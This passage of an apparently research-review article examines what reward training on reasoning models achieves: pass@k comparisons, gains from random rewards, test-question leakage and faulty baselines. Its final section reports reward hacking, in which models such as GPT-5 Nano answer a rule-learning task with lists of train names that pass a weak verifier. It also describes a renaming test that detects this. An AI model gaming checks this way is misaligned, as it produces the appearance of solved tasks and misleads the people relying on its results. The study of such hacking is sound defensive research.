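This rule gives no credit for lucky guesses, but it also rejects some sound solutions. A solver might notice that the zoo has three times as many animals as lions and write 3 × 4 = 12 without counting the elephants. This valid solution fails because it omits one quantity. The scores therefore measure agreement with a reference derivation, which is a narrower standard than sound reasoning.

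### How much pretraining on the second story is enough?

In the main story experiment, pretraining included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations but school problems with only two. The school problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data, depending on the model. Every model then received the same reward training, on equal numbers of zoo and school problems with 2 to 20 operations.

Reward training failed on the school problems when they made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

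About 100,000 of the reward problems were school problems, so the experiment doesn't show transfer to a story on which the model had never trained. It shows how familiar a story must be before rewards on that story can teach a model to do longer calculations in it. And 1% is not a small amount of data. If the shares refer to tokens, it is about 100 million tokens of very short problems.

Two experiments in the paper's appendix kept the pretraining mix fixed and varied the share of school problems in reward training. The table combines their main results with those of the first experiment.

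| School problems in pretraining | School share of reward training | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Failure |
| 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | Failure |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Success up to 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations only | 0% or 1% | Very little transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 10% | Pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |

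The fourth row is the most direct test of whether reward training helps a model apply a calculation it knows to a different story. Pretraining had covered long zoo problems and short school problems, but further reward training on zoo problems barely helped the model with long school problems. It learned to solve those only when they made up a reasonable share of the reward training. Its skill at zoo problems stayed stable even when all the reward problems were about schools.

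In the last row, rewarding the model only on zoo problems did improve its performance on school problems. Pretraining in this case had included a few long school problems, so the model may already have handled both stories in a similar way, and rewards for one could then strengthen both. The last row also shows that 1% is not a general threshold, since 0.1% was enough when the examples covered the full range of difficulty, though not when they were all trivial.

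Zhang and colleagues also found that correct school solutions closely resembled zoo solutions in structure on problems with up to 10 operations, but less so on longer ones. They interpret this drop as a sign of new reasoning structures. The scoring rule weakens that interpretation because it requires a correct solution to follow the graph of its own problem. Longer problems have many more possible graphs, so their solutions should resemble zoo solutions less anyway.

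### Rare successes and the training budget

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues offer an explanation for such thresholds in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026). They trained models with 1.3 million to 85 million parameters on a text game in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. The key sometimes fails by chance, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The player should switch to the hammer after the key fails twice.

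When the pretraining games showed this switch in at most one in 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs of reward training learned it. With four to eight times as much reward training, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the one-in-232 level. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of rollout groups in which at least one attempt made the switch and won. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch when that number was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80.

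The 0.1% that was too little for the school problems might therefore have been enough with a larger training budget. A single run near a threshold can also be misleading, because in most runs of the key-and-hammer game the model learned to switch for all nine obstacles or for none. In one run, the model learned to switch at an obstacle where it had never tried the alternative during reward training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that pretraining had given the models one mechanism for all the obstacles, though they did not check this by looking inside the models. Such a mechanism could also explain the transfer from zoos to schools in the last row of the table.

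### Longer calculations

To test longer calculations, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, divided equally among zoo, school and film festival stories. They then trained copies of the model with reinforcement learning, each on problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations (8 to 10 according to the paper's data table), 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20.

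On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On test problems with more than 10 operations, reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also improved pass@128, by up to 42 points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the model had seen in either stage of training, so a stored template can't explain the gain.

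The lack of a pass@128 gain on the short problems is weaker evidence than it seems. The pretrained model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts, so there was almost no room to improve.

The difficulty of the reward problems matters because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@128 is 72%, and a group of six rollouts, the size used in this study, contains a success about 6% of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@128 is about 1%, and one group in 1,700 contains a success. Zhang and colleagues call the range of difficulty where training is productive the "edge of competence". During training, the average reward rose in the two middle difficulty bands and stagnated in the easiest and hardest ones.

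They also compared reward training with more next-token training on the same kinds of problem, using equal amounts of compute. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, mostly next-token training followed by a little reward training gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a larger share of reward training worked better, but doing some next-token training first still beat reward training alone by 10.8 points.

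### Rewards for the steps

All these experiments trained the models with an outcome reward and used the strict rule only for testing. In another experiment, on problems with 11 to 14 operations, Zhang and colleagues added the step check to the reward:

R = α × R_outcome + (1 − α) × R_process

R_outcome is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and R_process is the share of quantities that the solution derives correctly. The solution 3 × 4 = 12 gets only one of the three quantities right, the number of lions. It would receive 1 under the outcome reward and about 0.47 under the combined reward with α = 0.2. Under a stricter version, which rewards the answer only if every step is right, it would receive 0.

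Adding the step check raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4 to 5 points and reduced structural errors, such as missing quantities. Some improvement was likely because the reward now matched the scoring rule. The gain on problems longer than those in reward training is more informative, because the model had to get the steps right on new graphs. But the step check needs the correct graph for every problem, and ordinary mathematics problems don't include one.

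### Do base models catch up?

Zhang and colleagues designed the study partly to address a dispute about larger models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems when each model had 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes existing solutions more probable and adds no fundamentally new ones.

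Wen and colleagues' objection to counting right answers from bad arguments is especially strong on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Blind guessing would solve 64% of the problems at k = 1,024, and a model's guesses can be better than blind. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B treated a rhombus as a square, put the centre of the figure in the wrong place and still got the correct answer, 480.

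On ordinary pass@k, Wen and colleagues got much the same curves as Yue and colleagues. The trained model had a lasting lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME only when they required sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. Even then, the effect was weaker on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training data, which contained only math problems with whole-number answers, did not suit Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers.

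Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. Among the hardest school arithmetic problems the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. Among the hardest AIME problems it solved, 5 of 6 did, after they excluded an ambiguous case. These checks show that the base model's successes were not all guesses, but six AIME problems are too few to establish how much guessing contributed.

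Wen and colleagues' automated judge could check far more solutions, but it made mistakes. They ran it three times on each solution and inspected some of its rejections by hand. Wrong acceptances matter more as k grows, because a single one is enough to count a problem as solved.

Guessing can't explain the whole disagreement, because the two groups also disagree about programming, where tests make lucky answers rare. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up in programming too. Wen and colleagues found that two 7-billion-parameter models kept their lead on recent programming problems with up to 1,024 attempts. The two studies used different starting models and training recipes. One of these recipes produced no clear lead in mathematics with many attempts, even when Wen and colleagues required sound reasoning.

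The experiment on longer calculations excluded lucky answers from its scoring and still produced both outcomes, with no pass@128 gain inside the pretraining range and a large gain just beyond it. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that Yue and colleagues tested familiar material, on which the base models had little left to gain. This alternative explanation is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without knowing the pretraining data. It also explains only why a trained model might fail to pull ahead at large k, not why it would fall behind.

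### Problems gained and problems lost

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public models to see whether trained models really do fall behind. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used, and the tests set limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one model showed a statistically supported early lead followed by a later loss, and that support was narrow and did not survive a correction for multiple tests.

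The token limit had a large effect. One model with 1.5 billion parameters showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. The base model wrote longer answers, and the lower limits cut off many more of them. On 1,060 competition problems at the highest limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model, but the results did not support a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. In Yang's own GRPO runs, which started from another 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four trained versions fell behind at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

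The losses came from a small group of problems. The base model of one pair solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reward training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Across the models, about 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve became practically unsolvable, usually because the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Other problems that had been just as hard became several times easier. Yang scored only final answers, so these results don't establish how many of the base model's rare correct answers came from sound reasoning.

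Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found a similar mixture of gains and losses in a 7-billion-parameter model. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of the gains may be luck, since a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Longer training mostly made the results worse. On two difficult benchmarks, another 15 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

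The total at large k can therefore fall even if the model has gained new abilities on some problems. The drop is still a loss, especially if the model now makes a confident error where it occasionally found a correct solution before.

### From tiny models to large ones

An experiment on a model with 100 million parameters can show that a cause is sufficient to produce an effect. When only the share of school problems in pretraining changes, and reward training goes from failure to success, that share must be responsible. But there is no reason to expect the same percentages and difficulty bands with a different generator, model size or training budget.

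Pretraining also matters in models that learned from ordinary text. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on web pages, encyclopedia articles and mathematics. On harder mathematics problems, adding 10 billion tokens of relevant text to pretraining increased the gain from reward training much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

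On school arithmetic, reward training applied directly to the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, reward training raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the SFT stage causes the narrowing. That can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had no SFT stage and still fell behind the pretrained models at large k. Bansal and colleagues also sampled only 32 attempts, so they would have missed a crossover at 200.

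*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reward training on a model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. This fits the idea that a single run can first extend what a model can solve and later only make its successes more reliable. The type of task also matters. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model trained to use tools started slightly behind its base model on one category of task but was 4 points ahead after 64 attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues reported.

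The tiny models are least informative about the effect of the unfamiliar story itself. A tiny model pretrained on 0% school problems has had no examples of anyone counting schools, whereas any large model has been trained on many texts about schools. The closest equivalent for a large model might be a newly invented notation. The test was also too easy in one respect, because the zoo and school problems come from the same generator and share much of their phrasing. The spy and detective stories that Es-sebbani and colleagues used for their satisfiability problems changed the text far more, and they lowered the accuracy of models up to 1,000 times larger than the tiny ones. Tests of whether larger models can combine skills they already have use string functions instead of stories.

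## Random rewards and leaked test questions

A benchmark score can rise after reward training even if the model depends on familiar text as much as before. The model may have learned to put its answers where the scoring program looks for them, or to rely more on a method it already knew. If the test questions were in its pretraining data, it may have become more likely to recall the published answers. One way to detect such gains is to train with rewards that contain no information about which answers are right.

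### Gains from a coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, with GRPO and five rewards. Some of the rewards were spurious, meaning that they were weakly, negatively or not at all related to the right answer. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the gains after 300 training steps.

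| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the third reward, the researchers kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Randomly rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of the answers, instead of half, eventually gave similar gains.

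Two other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly stayed flat or got worse under the spurious rewards, and the OLMo 2 models improved significantly only when the reward was for correct answers. The gains also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points. On the 2025 competition, whose questions are newer than all the models' training data, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The difference suggests that the 2024 questions leaked into the training data, but each competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

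### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that random rewards could have strengthened. Before training, 65% of the model's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, though the model couldn't run it. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted the output as 10.816653826391969 and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than those without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. On average across the rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

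The habit of writing code itself depends on surface patterns. The model stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in common problems, but it stopped writing code in their examples that rewrote a problem with a new story. Strengthening the habit could therefore raise scores on problems with standard wording but do little for the same mathematics worded differently.

The habit of writing code can also raise the score without any training. When the researchers made every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code can't explain all the gains from training. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer that contained code, the gain from the box reward disappeared, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the score on MATH-500.

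### How clipping could favour likely answers

GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so when a coin flip decides the reward, every answer has an average advantage of zero, and the increases and decreases in its probability should cancel out. Random rewards therefore can't work just because most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, since most of the penalized answers would be right too.

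Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, the part of GRPO that limits the size of an update, prevents this cancellation. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio r of its new probability to its old one, and maximizes

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and clip replaces any r outside the two limits with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If A is positive and r is already above 1.2, raising the token's probability further gains nothing, so the upward push vanishes. If A is negative and r is already below 0.8, the downward push vanishes.

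If the signs of A are random, the upward and downward pushes still cancel between the limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones, so clipping pulls a token's probability back whenever it passes either limit.

The pull is uneven because no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to pass the upper limit, so clipping can never push it down, but clipping does push it back up if it falls below 0.72. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, so clipping can push it down after a tiny rise. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely, and so do habits made of those tokens, such as starting a Python program.

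To test this account, the researchers turned off clipping in three ways. Random rewards then gave no reliable improvement in 650 steps, although scores in individual runs sometimes rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias outside language, in a repeated choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely to be chosen at the start, but a simpler algorithm without clipping did not. In their mathematics experiments with random rewards, the model's score stayed flat under two algorithms without this bias, while GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another.

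Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping causes the gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of the tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. But the larger part has a random direction and mostly cancels out over time, while a small bias adds up, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter. The scores from their training runs are better evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers also improved without clipping, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before its training became unstable and the score collapsed.

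Their own explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. If n of G rollouts are correct, assigning rewards by coin flip removes an average of n(G − n)/G from the total advantage that the correct answers should have received. With 16 rollouts, that loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But n(G − n)/G is also the total advantage that an accurate reward would have given the correct answers, so on average they have none left in either case. The formula may explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but it doesn't explain why they rise.

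### Completing a question from its beginning

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5's developers had unintentionally included test questions in its pretraining data. They gave models the first part of each question and checked whether the models could write the rest. Qwen2.5-7B completed "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" with the exact wording of the original question, which asks for how many n 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and then correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question from the same opening.

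The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly, in percent, after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (school competitions) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

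Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The drop to zero on the newest tests makes it very unlikely that the model was merely good at guessing how such questions end. The method is less reliable with longer excerpts. Given the first 80% of each question, even Llama completed 10% of the 2025 AIME questions exactly, presumably because the last words are often predictable.

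Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for evidence that random rewards work by improving recall, which leaked text alone doesn't show. As the model trained on rewards for wrong answers, it assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 but lower probability to the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. They also found neurons in the middle layers of the Qwen model whose activity they could scale up or down to raise or lower performance on the contaminated tests.

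These results support the recall explanation for MATH-500, but Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Questions would also meet that condition if training only made the answer readable or led the model to use code. Their other main example of contamination is Minerva, where spurious rewards also raised the score sharply. But in Wu and colleagues' test, the model could complete only one of Minerva's 272 questions. The model might have memorized answers without the exact wording of the questions, but format or a change of method would explain large gains on Minerva at least as easily.

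### Newly generated calculations

To rule out leakage, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. It takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them at random with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The set contains 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps, all generated after Qwen2.5's release. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of 5 steps, or 700 of 10 steps, and tested it on the other 300 of the same length.

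Many of the answers have long decimals, so a reward of 1 for an exact match would almost never occur. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward was instead

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. One of the 5-step problems has the answer 8586.00036544592. An answer of 8500 would earn about 0.49, and an answer of 8586 would earn more than 0.999. The second answer is easy to reach by adding the two large squares in the problem and skipping the complicated fraction between them, so a high reward doesn't always require the whole calculation.

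Accurate rewards gave steady gains at both lengths, and the trained model exceeded the best reward that the original model had earned in 16 attempts at each problem. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers gave small, unstable gains at most, and these were smaller still on the longer problems. Performance collapsed when the researchers reversed the accurate reward.

Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment shows that random rewards don't improve mathematical ability in general, but it doesn't isolate leakage, because RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in the kind of problem, the training questions and the form of the reward. A change of method may help less on long decimal calculations than on competition problems.

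Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains without leaked questions. They trained successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 and tested them on computer-generated school arithmetic. In one experiment, they trained an earlier and a later checkpoint on the same answers, written by the earlier one, with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. The training data were identical, so the difference must be due at least partly to the checkpoints themselves.

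But nearly all of the later checkpoint's average gain came from its best run, which rose from 13.5% to 80%. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points each. Random rewards can therefore lead to a large improvement but usually don't, and an experiment with only a few runs could easily find a large gain or almost none.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The random tokens contained no arithmetic, so the model can't have learned any from them. The instruction also specified how to write the final answer, so better formatting may account for part of the gain.

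### Starting scores that were too low

A gain also looks larger if the evaluation understates the score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reward training, including *Spurious Rewards*, with the developers' official figures and with standardized evaluations. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the original model when the original was properly evaluated. Possible causes include an unsuitable prompt, a program that misses answers in an unexpected format, a poor sampling temperature and a low limit on answer length. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair because some of the official figures come from prompts with worked examples, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should still beat such prompts, which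 require no training.

Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B's starting score on MATH-500 at 41.6%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty verifiers, describes a study of noisy rewards that put it at 4.82%. Training can add nearly 37 points to the lower score just by bringing the model up to the starting score that Shao and colleagues measured.

Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question, substantially lowered the scores of Qwen's base models. In their replication, most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it already had without the template. Shao and colleagues' follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points, to about 69%. Measured from that score, the gain from random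 rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 2, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 9.7. The trained models might also do better with another prompt, so a fair evaluation would choose the best prompt for each model using questions outside the test.

### The range of training prompts

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Training on the mathematics problems raised the model's scores on MATH and AMC, while training on the varied prompts barely changed its MATH score and lowered its AMC score.

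OLMo 3 did not benefit from either set. When it trained on 100 mathematics problems with random rewards after supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only 2 or 3 points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed after about 400 steps.

The researchers think that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts make a model give its usual responses even more often. This helps if those responses are usually right and hurts otherwise. On a broad set, the rewards reinforce arbitrary responses to all kinds of prompts, and the model's output becomes increasingly random.

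This explanation is plausible, but the two sets differ in topic and size as well as range. Training on 100 varied prompts and on 10,000 mathematics problems would separate these factors. Size is probably not the main factor for Qwen, since Shao and colleagues got their gains with a much larger set of mathematics problems. The study's results also don't support the claim that the effect depends entirely on the prompts, because the narrow sets helped one model and harmed the other.

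Clay and colleagues also varied how much information the reward contains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it solved in 4% of attempts before training. A reward for the final answer raised this to 10%, and a reward with partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. The model clearly learned something from partial credit that it could not have learned from random rewards. But the researchers tested it on the same problem, so the result doesn't show whether it could use the method on other problems.

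### Which explanations can hold together

The model could already produce leaked answers, the code habit and better formatting, and training might make each more frequent. More than one of these effects can occur in the same model, even on the same question. Wu and colleagues argue that clipping favours memorized answers once the model has learned the answer format, because those answers already have a high probability.

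The disagreement is sharper over why these behaviours become more frequent when the reward is random. If clipping is necessary, the gains that Chen, Li and colleagues saw without it must be chance. If model strength is enough, the two OLMo 2 checkpoints should not have responded so differently to the same answers and rewards. Since results vary widely between runs, random updates may occasionally strengthen a useful habit, with clipping making some changes more likely than others.

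The results on generated arithmetic show that leakage can't be the only cause of gains from random rewards, but it remains a strong explanation for much of the gain on MATH-500. Low starting scores are compatible with every other explanation and leave less of the gain to explain.

### What a higher score can establish

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that many reported gains come partly from real improvement and partly from leaked test questions, unequal budgets and a greater willingness to answer. Willingness to answer can raise scores because a model that used to decline difficult questions will get some of them right if it starts guessing.

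If an evaluator uses new questions, equal budgets and grading that ignores the format of the answer, a higher score shows that the trained model solves more problems of that kind within that budget. It doesn't show that the information in the reward caused the improvement. To test that, the evaluator also needs to train a second copy of the starting model with random rewards, as *Spurious Rewards* recommends, and repeat both kinds of training several times.

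In the original experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points on MATH-500, but learning may account for more of the gain than that difference. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The two copies of the model may therefore have reached fairly similar scores in different ways.

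Even a well-controlled gain doesn't show that the model depends less on familiar text, because new questions can closely resemble old ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that training on a benchmark's training questions gave nearly the same score as training on its test questions. A model that had learned the benchmark's typical phrasing and methods would do well on both sets of questions. Measuring dependence on the wording still requires matched pairs of problems.

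## Answer checkers that accept a list of names as a rule

Unlike a random reward, a verifier can be accurate in what it checks but still check less than the task requires. The model can then earn the full reward with an answer made only of surface patterns.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues examined such a case in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each task describes some trains and the cars they pull, and states which go east and which go west. The model must write a general rule that explains the directions.

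### One answer, two sets of names

In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. "A train goes east if it carries a red car" is a real rule because it also applies to trains the model hasn't seen. The shortcut is to answer "Train 0 goes east. Train 1 goes west," which repeats the examples and predicts nothing about a third train.

A common kind of verifier applies the model's answer to the trains in the task and checks that it gives the correct direction for each one. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. A general rule and a list of train names can both pass this check. Comparing the answer with a reference rule would not solve the problem, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

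Their solution is isomorphic perturbation testing. A program gives every train and car a new name but leaves the colours and other attributes alone, so train 0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1. It then checks the same answer against the renamed task. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it mentions train 0, a name that is no longer in the task. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

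The test depends on the model answering only once. If the researchers had renamed the trains and asked again, as in an ordinary matched pair, the model could have listed the new names, passed both times, and seemed robust to renaming.

Some of the lists were disguised as general rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, but it identified each car by name. The renaming test catches this too. However, it would miss a rule that describes the cars of each eastbound train in full and joins the descriptions with "or", because such a rule doesn't depend on names. Detecting that would require testing the rule on trains that were not in the task.

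### Results on 1,000 tasks

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty, and each model gave one answer per task. The table shows nine of the 16 models and settings.

| Model | Tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 80% | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 68% | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 55% | 0 |
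| GPT-5 Nano | 47% | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 39% | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 45% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 47% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in any of the models they classify as having no RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three sizes of Ministral 3. They found shortcuts in the GPT-5 family and in OLMo 3.1, but not in the two OLMo 3 models.

Across all 16 models and settings, the paper counts 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, out of 8,000 answers in each group. (The rows of its table add up to 41 and 459.) GPT-5 Nano produced most of them, but without it there are still more shortcuts in the harder levels (128) than in the easier ones (4).

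GPT-5 Nano used the shortcut 37 times on the second-easiest quarter of the tasks and 184 times on the hardest quarter. Much of this increase occurred because the model failed to find a valid rule more often on harder tasks, and it only needs a list when it hasn't found the real rule. Among the cases where it found no valid rule, the share in which it used the shortcut rose moderately, from about 57% to about 76%.

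The effect of reasoning effort on GPT-5 Mini has a different explanation, which is that the model used the shortcut on a larger share of the tasks it failed to solve with a real rule. According to the paper's text, the number of tasks on which it used the shortcut rose from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high, again out of 1,000 (the table has 83). Over the same range, the number it failed to solve with a real rule fell from about 450 to about 200, so the shortcut's share of those tasks rose from none to about 40%.

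### Other reasoning models without the shortcut

The comparison suggests that reward training causes the shortcut, but these are all finished models, and their labels are uncertain. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. They classify Ministral 3 as a reasoning model without RLVR, but *Ministral 3* (2026), the developer's own report, describes GRPO training on mathematics and code for the reasoning versions, though not for the instruction-following ones.

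A larger set of results weakens the pattern further. AIML-TUDA's online *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* lists several newer reasoning models with no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, among them GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's older o3 Mini has 140. More effort doesn't always mean more shortcuts either. GPT-5 Nano had 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had 4, 57 and 11 at the same levels.

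How readily a model learns to cheat may depend as much on its model family as on the use of rewards. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to cheat. The researchers had trouble getting Qwen 3 models to cheat through reinforcement learning. In separate fine-tuning experiments, cheating spread across coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS than in Qwen 3.

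The two larger OLMo models are a closer comparison because, according to Helff and colleagues, OLMo 3.1 used the same setup as OLMo 3 with a longer period of reward training. The number of shortcut answers rose from 0 to 13, while the share of tasks solved with a real rule fell from 45% to 39%. This fits the idea that longer optimization brings out shortcuts, though 13 answers in 1,000 is a small number.

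### The same model trained with two verifiers

To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoint on the train tasks for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. One copy earned its reward by passing the extensional check, and the other by passing the check with renamed trains. They scored both copies out of 10 with both verifiers throughout training.

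For about the first 250 steps, the copy trained with the weak verifier scored similarly on that verifier and on the renamed tasks. After that, its reward from the weak verifier kept climbing while its score on the renamed tasks levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with renamed tasks.

This is much stronger evidence than the comparison across families, because only the verifier can explain a systematic difference between the copies. But it shows only that the weak verifier caused the shortcut, not that reinforcement learning as such does, since both copies received reward training and only one learned the shortcut. The released OLMo 3 7B model, which had gone through its developers' own reward training, never used the shortcut in 1,000 tasks.

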